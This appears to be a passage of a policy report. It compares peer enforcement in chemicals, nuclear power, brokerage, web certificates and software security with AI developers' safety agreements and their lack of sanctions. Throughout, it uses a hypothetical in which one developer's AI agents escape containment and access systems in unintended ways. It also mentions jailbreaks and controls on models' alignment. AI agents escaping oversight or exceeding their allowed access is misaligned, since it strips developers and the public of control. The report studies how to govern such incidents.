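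Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) reported in 2000 that it had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear power industry's institute, by contrast, had twice sent the federal regulator its assessment of a member.

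King and Lenox used a public register to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

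By that measure, members were dirtier than non-members. They were also larger and better known. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster. Relative to similar plants, members improved more slowly than non-members. Cunningham had already warned in *Policing Pollution* (1994) that the programme suffered from collective-action problems.

Firms chose whether to join, so the difference may come from which firms joined rather than from the programme. King and Lenox partly addressed this by also comparing each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as an old factory, but not of things that change. If a company joined because it was about to expand its dirtiest operations and expected criticism, its record would worsen after joining even if the programme helped.

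Comparing members with non-members could also miss a benefit of the programme. Responsible Care asked members to check the environmental practices of their suppliers and customers, and to train them where necessary. If non-members improved as a result, the programme would be working, but members would look no better by comparison.

*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two ways such programmes can go wrong besides free riding. In adverse selection, the firms with the most to hide are the keenest to join. In moral hazard, a firm makes less effort once membership protects it from outside pressure. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and concluded that explicit sanctions, such as expelling violators, can keep a programme from attracting a disproportionate share of poor performers.

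Adverse selection is probably a smaller problem among frontier developers, since most of the leading ones have signed the main agreements. Moral hazard could still arise, because a developer can cite the White House accord whenever a customer or lawmaker asks about safety, whether or not the developer has changed anything since signing.

A programme can also benefit companies without making them behave better. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after Responsible Care began. If the programme reassured investors without reducing pollution, companies may have had less reason to press one another to improve.

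Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion is very costly for the plant's owner, while routine emissions mostly harm other people, so members may have had more reason to follow the safety advice. AI developers may likewise take more care to protect their own systems than to warn their rivals.

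### Outside auditors and regulators

By the time King and Lenox's findings reached the press, the industry was changing its Responsible Care programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted the industry's reply that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that third parties would verify new security rules. The association later made outside certification a condition of membership. Basta, writing in the trade press, called the programme's move to mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, reports that a federal document credited the research with helping to improve the programme.

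King also concluded that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance and outside pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The two studies of Responsible Care's effect on pollution cannot test whether certification helped, because their data end in 1996 and 2001, before the association required it.

Better evidence on auditing comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors working under these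 rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment assigned factories to the new system at random, so selection can't explain the result. It changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish which mattered most. Still, it gives AI developers a reason not to let each company choose and pay its own auditor. The White House accord leaves open whether companies may do so.

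Regulators also affect whether firms police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American factories that had committed to finding and reporting their own violations of environmental law. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had often broken the law before. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can't replace ordinary enforcement. A developer with a poor safety record may therefore need closer inspection than others that have made the same promises.

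### A handful of developers instead of a thousand farmers

Each community that Ostrom studied shared a resource within one country and depended on it heavily. The largest had about 15,000 users. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they sell their products worldwide and could keep operating without their safety agreements.

The small number of developers has some advantages, since each has a large stake in the industry's reputation and none can go unnoticed. But an agreement among four developers would lose a quarter of its members by expelling one. And if the accused firm steps aside, as a Valencian syndic does, only its competitors are left to judge it. The developers would also have fewer cases to learn from than Castellón, where everyone learned from hundreds of fines a year what usually followed an offence.

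Farmers could see water running into a neighbour's field, and King and Lenox could check chemical companies because factories were legally required to report their emissions. AI developers can also observe some of each other's conduct. One developer can buy access to another's released model and test it, and already has commercial reasons to do so. But such testing wouldn't reveal skipped tests or hidden escapes. Developers could make more breaches visible by agreeing to publish specified test results before each release.

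Taking water out of turn did limited damage, so a village could be lenient with a first offense. The danger was greater in the Japanese village of Shiwa during a severe drought, when anyone who broke a dike to get water could do great harm to the others. Even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over. The equivalent for the most hazardous AI tests would be to have outside inspectors present while the tests run.

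Castellón's farmers also had time for penalties to increase gradually. They expected to remain neighbours for life, and the kinds of offence they committed barely changed between 1443 and 1486. AI developers replace their models within months, which leaves little time to escalate to a serious penalty.

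## Case histories: nuclear operators, brokers, browser makers and software vendors

Four modern industries have enforced safety or conduct rules on large companies that, unlike Castellón's farmers, had lawyers, trade secrets and shareholders. Each industry has taken at least one serious case as far as its rules allowed. They differ in who monitors, what starts a case, what steps follow, who decides, and what happens to a firm that still refuses to comply.

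### Nuclear operators: private grades from colleagues

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to police its own standards, and that December the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his counterparts that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed history of the change, Rees judged it a surprising success for self-regulation.

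INPO inspects each plant every two years with a team of about 20 people. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the federal commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the inspections. A third of the inspectors are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, then spends two weeks on site, where it also watches the operators work in a simulator. INPO matches industry salaries, which lets it hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

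INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president shows all the grades to the chief executives, with nobody else in the room, and anyone whose plant got a 4 must explain it on the spot. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment", according to Taylor and Wolak (2012) in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*.

The inspection reports go only to the plant's owner. At first INPO sent them to every utility, but the chief executives worried about the risks of putting such criticism in writing, and inspectors softened it. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said that discussions became more candid once the reports were confidential. AI developers could likewise share grades but keep the details confidential, so that C and D would learn B's grade without seeing B's logs.

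Insurance adds a financial reason to care about the grade. American nuclear operators insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which looks at the grades and charges well-run plants less. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else. None had tried by 2011. (Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, favours a mutual insurer for AI developers too.)

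### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

INPO's hardest early case was Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The fullest record is a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the utility's board. The utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
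| Winter 1984–85 | INPO tells the chief executive and chief operating officer that managers won't confront poor work | Improvement is slow |
| January 1986 | INPO gives the plant a 5, and Pate writes to the chief executive | Executives react defensively |
| April 1986 | Pate meets both executives privately, and a small team checks on progress | The team finds more problems with the operators, and Pate writes to the chief executive again |
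| Autumn 1986 | INPO inspects again, earlier than normal | Some areas have improved, and the grade rises to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC shuts the plant | Operators had been sleeping on duty |
| April 1987 | INPO forms a panel of five people from the industry, at the chief executive's request | The utility sends the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel |
| August 1987 | Pate briefs a committee of the utility's board | He predicts that any improvements won't last |
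| December 1987 | INPO demands the utility's internal interviews about the sleeping | The utility refuses, then gives way |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board and asks the utility to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC | The president resigns within weeks |

INPO gradually shared its concerns with more people, starting with two executives and ending with everyone who could hurt or replace them. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a 5 as a grade that triggers a shutdown, but more than a year passed between the first 5 and the shutdown. INPO even improved the grade a few months before the shutdown. At about that time, according to the utility's later investigation, nearly every control-room operator was dozing or inattentive at one time or another.

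*Changing Business as Usual* also credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but the regulator's records point to a tip. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, the NRC's executive director, Stello (1988), told the commissioners that the order followed information received that month about operators sleeping, playing video games and leaving the control room unattended. Pate identified the informants as engineers from General Electric. The utility had hired six of them to make the operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after warning the utility's managers without success. In *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List*, Cowgill (1987) scheduled inspectors to watch the plant around the clock from March 27, four days before the shutdown order.

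INPO had more influence on who took the blame. The utility removed the plant manager, supervisors and operators from their jobs and told the NRC that the problem was at the plant. Pate argued that headquarters had caused it by ignoring years of warnings, and that nobody there had been held accountable. He needed the interviews to prove how bad things had been, but the chief operating officer handed them over only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an "inherent right to know the relevant facts". The interviews, a stack of paper seven inches thick, described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The utility had never written up any conclusions from them.

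Pennsylvania Governor Robert Casey cited the letter in a demand for formal public hearings, most of which the NRC declined to hold (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 1988). Austin had told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In March, the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) recorded that the chief executive would retire in April.

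The NRC could impose fines and shut the plant down, which INPO could not. It proposed to fine the company $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. When the NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the total cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including repairs and replacement power.

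INPO had no authority to dismiss Philadelphia Electric's executives, but the company's board did, so Pate gave the board evidence which the executives had played down. Developers A, C and D could write a similar right into their agreement, to take an unresolved complaint to B's directors. The complaint would naturally go to the board committee on safety that the White House accord already provides for.

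Nuclear plants have become more reliable since INPO began. American reactors produced less than half their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, and unplanned outages became rarer after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak give INPO part of the credit, but they also point to mergers that left fewer, more experienced operators and to pricing that rewarded plants for running steadily. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body that the industry funds can judge it impartially.

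Utilities in the 1980s also had less to fear from one another than AI developers do. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices that regulators set, so a chief executive could lend engineers to a struggling plant without helping a rival. When the oil-spill commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, it warned that oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear utilities do and might not want competitors to see it. That concern about secrecy applies at least as strongly to AI developers. The commission also insisted that the new body be separate from the industry's lobbying association.

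### Brokers: a private court that the law stands behind

Federal law requires almost every American firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Member firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it.

FINRA's staff examine firms, scan trading data by computer and review investor complaints, of which they received nearly 12,000 in 2024. Firms must also report some of their own violations. Any of these can start a case. FINRA can then demand documents and testimony under its Rule 8210, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. Developer A has no comparable way to make Developer B hand over its logs.

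A minor violation may end with a cautionary letter, which doesn't count as formal discipline. In a more serious case, the enforcement staff tell the firm what charges they intend to recommend and let it reply in writing. Most firms settle at this point. If one doesn't, the staff file a complaint, and a panel of three hears the evidence. FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions* says the chair is a FINRA employee from a separate office and the other two members come mainly from a pool of current and former industry people. The panel consults published guidelines on penalties and gives its reasons in writing.

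The firm can appeal to a national council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The penalty doesn't take effect while the council considers the appeal. That protects firms from mistaken penalties, but it would be a poor rule for AI developers because a dangerous test could go ahead during the appeal.

FINRA's *Key Statistics* give the results for five years:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
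|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits, $ million | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

FINRA expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 people in those years. It can remove a dishonest broker and leave the rest of the firm in business, so it seldom needs to expel a firm. AI developers can't bar one of B's managers from the profession, and a sanction against B also falls on staff who did nothing wrong.

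A law firm counted 431 actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). It counts cases differently from FINRA, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The firm also found that fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*, they would have fallen by 15% without a single $26 million fine against the broker Robinhood.

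Critics accuse FINRA of being too soft on large firms. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply, according to *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026), which discusses a proposal to copy FINRA for AI developers. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits found at least 13 candidates.

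Small firms have the opposite complaint. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire as actions against firms* (2026) reports that their executives believe FINRA picks on them because they can't afford to fight back. Both complaints could be true if penalties that close a small firm are a routine expense for a large one. According to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Report From FINRA Enforcement External Review* (2026), FINRA staff sometimes demand fines far above the published guidelines and justify them by pointing to earlier settlements, few of which went before a panel.

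FINRA has been giving accused firms more say. In March 2026 it began contacting firms before sending a cautionary letter and gave them 30 days to answer proposed charges. It also started a pilot in which a firm that reports its own violation may investigate and fix the problem before FINRA opens a case, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Unveils Changes To Enforcement Program To Increase Transparency And Efficiency*. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* reports that two outside reviewers made 24 recommendations in June, including a neutral person to rule on demands for information that a firm considers excessive. AI developers would need a similar referee from the start, since a developer could call almost any request for its logs excessive.

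The most serious failure came under FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, and so the dealers' profit, at 25 cents or more. The dealers enforced this practice on one another effectively, although it cheated the public. The SEC later found that they had harassed colleagues who offered customers better prices, and that the NASD had failed to act.

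In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD and made it give people from outside the industry a majority on its board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that FINRA, its successor, has asked the SEC to approve an industry majority. AI developers that police one another could also come to protect their own interests, for example by punishing a member for publishing more safety information than the others want to.

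### Browser makers: the power to cut off a market

A website proves its identity with a digital document called a certificate. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking who controls the site. A careless authority might give a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, so browser makers such as Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which authorities their products will trust. If a browser stops trusting an authority, its users see a full-page security warning when they visit the websites of that authority's customers.

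Authorities record their certificates in public logs that nobody can secretly alter, so anyone can look for mistakes. An authority that makes a mistake must publish an incident report on a Mozilla website. Under current rules, it must post a preliminary report within 72 hours and a full report within two weeks. The full report must include a timeline, the root cause and the repairs the authority promises to make, with dates. Anyone, including competing authorities, may question the report in public.

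Mistakes are common, and browser makers don't normally punish an authority for reporting one. They look at whether it understood the cause and kept its promises. The same approach helps developer A tell an honest mistake from bad faith. A can learn little about B's motives from one missing notice, but would learn much more from a year of B's public answers and whether it met its deadlines.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said its staff had issued 23 such certificates as tests, and it dismissed the employees responsible. Google quickly found more, and Symantec then admitted to 164 others for real websites and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. As a mild first sanction, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates publicly from June 2016,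 before it required this of other authorities.

In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates. Google's inquiry began with 127 and grew to cover at least 30,000 that Symantec's partners had issued without proper supervision. In March, Google proposed to phase out its trust in Symantec's certificates. Symantec called the accusation exaggerated, put the number of faulty certificates at 127 and said they had harmed no consumers. This defence closely resembles B's claim that its agents damaged nothing.

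After months of negotiation, Google set a timetable for its Chrome browser to stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Chrome stopped trusting those issued before June 2016 in April 2018, and the rest of those issued under Symantec's old system in October. Symantec had by then sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a share in DigiCert. Mozilla planned to follow in October 2018 but postponed the last step because, despite a year's notice, more than 1% of the million most popular websites still hadn't replaced their certificates. The sanction threatened these websites even though they had done nothing wrong.

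The Entrust case moved faster and disrupted customers less. In March 2024 Entrust discovered that over 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to a policy document. The fault was trivial, but the rules gave Entrust five days to cancel the certificates, and it refused because this would inconvenience its customers. In May Mozilla listed Entrust's recent failures and asked for a full explanation. Outside critics found the answer inadequate, partly because Entrust had made similar promises after earlier incidents.

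On June 27 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and the change took effect in November. Mozilla and Apple set similar dates. Existing certificates stayed valid until they expired, so websites could switch suppliers at their next renewal. In January 2025 another competitor, Sectigo, announced that it was buying Entrust's public certificate business. The browser makers punished Entrust more for the pattern of broken commitments documented in the public reports than for the missing link.

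Symantec and Entrust had less power than the browser makers, because they depended on the browsers for their customers while the browser makers could turn to dozens of other certificate authorities. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it had some commercial interest in the outcome. Suspicion of its motives was limited because the evidence was public and Mozilla, a rival browser maker, reached its own decision from the same reports.

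### Software vendors: a deadline instead of a judge

A researcher who finds a security flaw in another company's software can't make the company fix it, but can report the flaw privately and publish it after a fixed time, whether or not a fix is ready. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes such reports to vendors, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a team of researchers that Google set up in 2014, gives vendors 90 days.

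Project Zero is the closest of these examples to peer enforcement among AI developers. Google competes with Microsoft and Apple and has no authority over either, yet its researchers study their products and give both companies deadlines. They apply the same deadlines to Google's own software.

In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, a senior security manager at Microsoft, complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers might suffer. A month later Google kept its deadline but added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had a fix scheduled, so it no longer treated a vendor that was nearly ready the same as one that had done nothing.

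Suspicion of commercial motives was stronger in 2018, when another Google security team found a flaw in the Android installer for the game Fortnite. The game's maker, Epic Games, had avoided Google's app store and its 30% fee. Epic fixed the flaw within two days and asked Google to withhold the details for 90 days, but Google published them a week after the fix, in line with its standard policy. Epic's chief executive called this irresponsible. Google's best defence was that its published policy had set the timing before anyone knew it would apply to Epic.

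A fixed deadline also makes the threat to publish believable. In the game-theory example, punishing B also hurt A, so A was tempted to forgive B, and B could expect this. A researcher who for years has published every flaw left unfixed at the deadline would damage that record by making an exception.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues measured how publishing a software flaw affects how quickly the vendor fixes it. They studied flaws from the early 2000s in the records of CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. Once a flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix on any given day.

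Vendors also moved faster on severe flaws, and more slowly on flaws that someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed. The second result suggests that it matters who publishes, perhaps because vendors take a respected neutral centre more seriously than a stranger. However, the researchers could only observe which flaws became public, and a finder may be more willing to publish when a fix is close, which would exaggerate the effect. They got consistent results from a second dataset.

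Project Zero's own figures are consistent with this. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. They fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported from 2019 to 2021 under the 90-day rule. Vendors may also have become faster for other reasons, such as releasing updates more often.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes some details within a week of reporting a flaw. It names the vendor and the product and gives the report date and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Google said the aim was to alert companies that build the vendor's code into their own products, so that they could prepare to pass on the fix. The notice also lets everyone see that a deadline is running.

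AI developers could copy this almost unchanged. On the day A asks B about the escaped agents, A could tell C and D that it has raised a possible serious incident and that B has 30 days to answer. C and D would learn that someone was enforcing the agreement, as Castellón's farmers learned from public fines, and B would not yet have to reveal anything confidential. B might still object that the notice makes it look guilty before anyone has checked the facts.

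### What stood behind each sanction

| | Nuclear operators | Brokers | Certificate authorities | Software vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | INPO's staff and other utilities' experts | FINRA's staff | Anyone who reads the public logs | Outside researchers |
| What starts a case | A scheduled inspection | An examination, a complaint or the firm's own report | A faulty certificate | A private report of a flaw |
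| Who decides | INPO on grades, the NRC on closure | A panel, then the SEC and the courts | Each browser maker | The finder, by a fixed rule |
| Last resort | An appeal to the board and the regulator | Expulsion | Loss of trust | Publication |
| Where its force comes from | The regulator and the board | The law | Control of the browsers | Customers, and fear of attackers |

INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant. That period is the best test of what the peers could do without the regulator. The utility wrote improvement plans and reorganised its management, but its operators kept sleeping on duty. The board's committee asked Pate for a briefing only after the shutdown began costing money. The insurer seems to have mattered less, since Pate's chronology mentions no threat to premiums or cover.

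FINRA depends even more plainly on government, because expulsion ends a broker's business only where the law makes membership compulsory. From 2004 the SEC ran a voluntary programme in which large investment banks assessed their own risks. It closed the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed". Government also had to correct the self-regulator in 1996.

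Certificate authorities and browser makers have written common rules in a joint forum since 2005, but the forum can't punish anyone. Critics publicly pressed Entrust, a certificate authority, for months with little result until Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting its new certificates. An AI developer that refused to cooperate would face similar pressure only from companies it depends on, such as suppliers of chips or cloud computing. Several of the largest cloud providers also develop frontier models, so they would be judging competitors.

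A firm can publish a flaw without any of these powers, so publication is the most promising model for firms of equal standing. But it puts pressure on the vendor partly by endangering innocent users, because attackers can exploit the flaw until the vendor fixes it and customers install the fix. Similarly, a developer that published exactly how B's agents escaped could help other people's agents escape. Project Zero avoids this risk when it announces only that a deadline is pending, but nobody has yet measured whether such notices speed up fixes.

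Software researchers can also take apart a program that is already on sale, an advantage that AI developers lack. A deadline would help A only after A had learned of the escape, whether from an evaluator, an employee or B itself.

The four systems differ greatly in speed. Three years passed between INPO's first warning and the removal of Peach Bottom's top executives, and about as long between the first improper Symantec certificates and Google's final withdrawal of trust. Entrust lost browser trust about eight months after its worst mistake. Project Zero reaches its last step in about three months, and is the only one of the four that could finish a case before an AI developer had replaced the model in dispute.

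## The agreements and laws that bind AI developers, and what follows a breach

Google could hold Microsoft to a 90-day deadline because it had published the deadline before it found the flaw. AI developers have put many safety promises in writing since 2023, but they made most of them to governments, and the text of their main agreement with one another is not public. How much any of these documents would help one developer hold another to its promises depends on what duty the document creates, who checks compliance, who settles disputes and what follows a breach.

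### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples of each. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Threats include the people who try to break into or manipulate a model, and their methods. Capabilities of concern include help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

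Only members receive this information. The Forum admits companies that build and deploy frontier models, show a commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to its work. xAI isn't among the six companies in the pilot, so it won't receive a warning that OpenAI sends through the Forum.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had used some of this material to write guidance on biology and hacking questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. It next planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum. The progress report doesn't give the number of warnings or break them down by company, so outsiders can't tell whether some members mostly receive warnings and send few.

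The same progress report describes a voluntary agreement that "enables" the signatories to share information. If the contract only enables sharing, B does not breach it by withholding a warning. The clearest obligation falls on whoever receives a warning, because members may use shared information only for nine listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and safety research. If B warned A about a weakness and A used the information to build a better product, A would be in breach.

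The Forum has described its agreement without publishing the text. The unpublished terms include:

- whether a member ever has to share anything, and how soon
- who hears a complaint that a member withheld or misused information
- what a member owes the others if it breaks the rules
- whether the others can suspend or expel it, and whether it can appeal

Such terms may exist, since the members' lawyers spent a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections. Private terms can still deter members, because they know what they signed. But if the group disciplined a member, lawmakers and customers might never find out.

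In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuous, usually voluntary exchange of information among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a company's formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the work of containing the damage during the event.

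The duty that A, B, C and D created for themselves doesn't fit any of these. Like incident reporting, it is compulsory and depends on a specific event, but the notice goes to competitors. The Forum keeps sharing and reporting apart because a company would share less if warning other firms could expose it to a legal duty to report. It also argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty would flood the authorities with minor reports.

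By that reasoning, B's harmless escape belongs in a reporting channel where nobody can require B to disclose it. The argument is convincing for small anomalies, of which a large developer may have many every day. It is weaker for escaped agents, because a company has strong reasons to keep quiet about such near misses.

### Earlier pledges to governments

In July 2023 leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would put their models through internal and external testing and work towards sharing information about risks. After the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the pledges under a new president. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Several companies had made progress on testing and security, though they might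 have done that work without the pledges.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

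Under the Seoul commitments, each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had reached that threshold. Some signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty. The commitments still had a lasting effect, because about a dozen companies wrote frameworks, and American states later made such frameworks compulsory.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, fills one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of protection:

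1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

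The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards. This is their only joint commitment, because the four layers concern how each company runs itself. None of the layers requires a company to tell its competitors, the government or the public about an incident. If B had signed, its agents' escape would suggest that its controls had failed, but its silence afterwards would not break the accord.

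The accord also gives A no way to check B's controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it provides for no common auditor and no single method of testing. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) noted that the companies choose their own auditors. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objected that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. The Gujarat experiment supports that worry, because auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported false results.

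The accord has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, so nobody is responsible for settling a disagreement between two signatories about what "robust" controls are. Londono suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, might punish a company for breaking a public promise. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, not the commission, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

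On December 3, 2026, officials met the companies and set the first dates. CNA (2026) reported what each company now has to do:

| By | Milestone |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from getting into systems unexpectedly |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
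| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to enforce by reputation. Until January a signatory could say it was still working on its controls, but from then on a journalist or a rival can ask which auditor it hired. The milestones are modest, though. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting on time, and they may hire auditors a month before they have any minimum standards to audit against. Each company can meet its deadline with its own standards, unless they adopt common ones from a body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

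### The Paris declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and AI companies on November 9, 2026, for what became the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Microsoft signed, although it had not signed the White House accord.

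The Paris Call resembles the agreement among A, B, C and D more than the accord does, because it covers warnings. The signatories promised to strengthen early warning and notification of serious incidents, including cases where developers may lose control of a model, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers also promised to publish their models' known risks, build in ways to shut the models down, and let qualified independent experts test them.

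The declaration leaves the details of the warnings for later and sets no deadline, whether 72 hours or any other. The signatories agreed only to study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or system of sanctions. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau said he had nothing against the declaration's content but expected it to fail without regulators to follow up.

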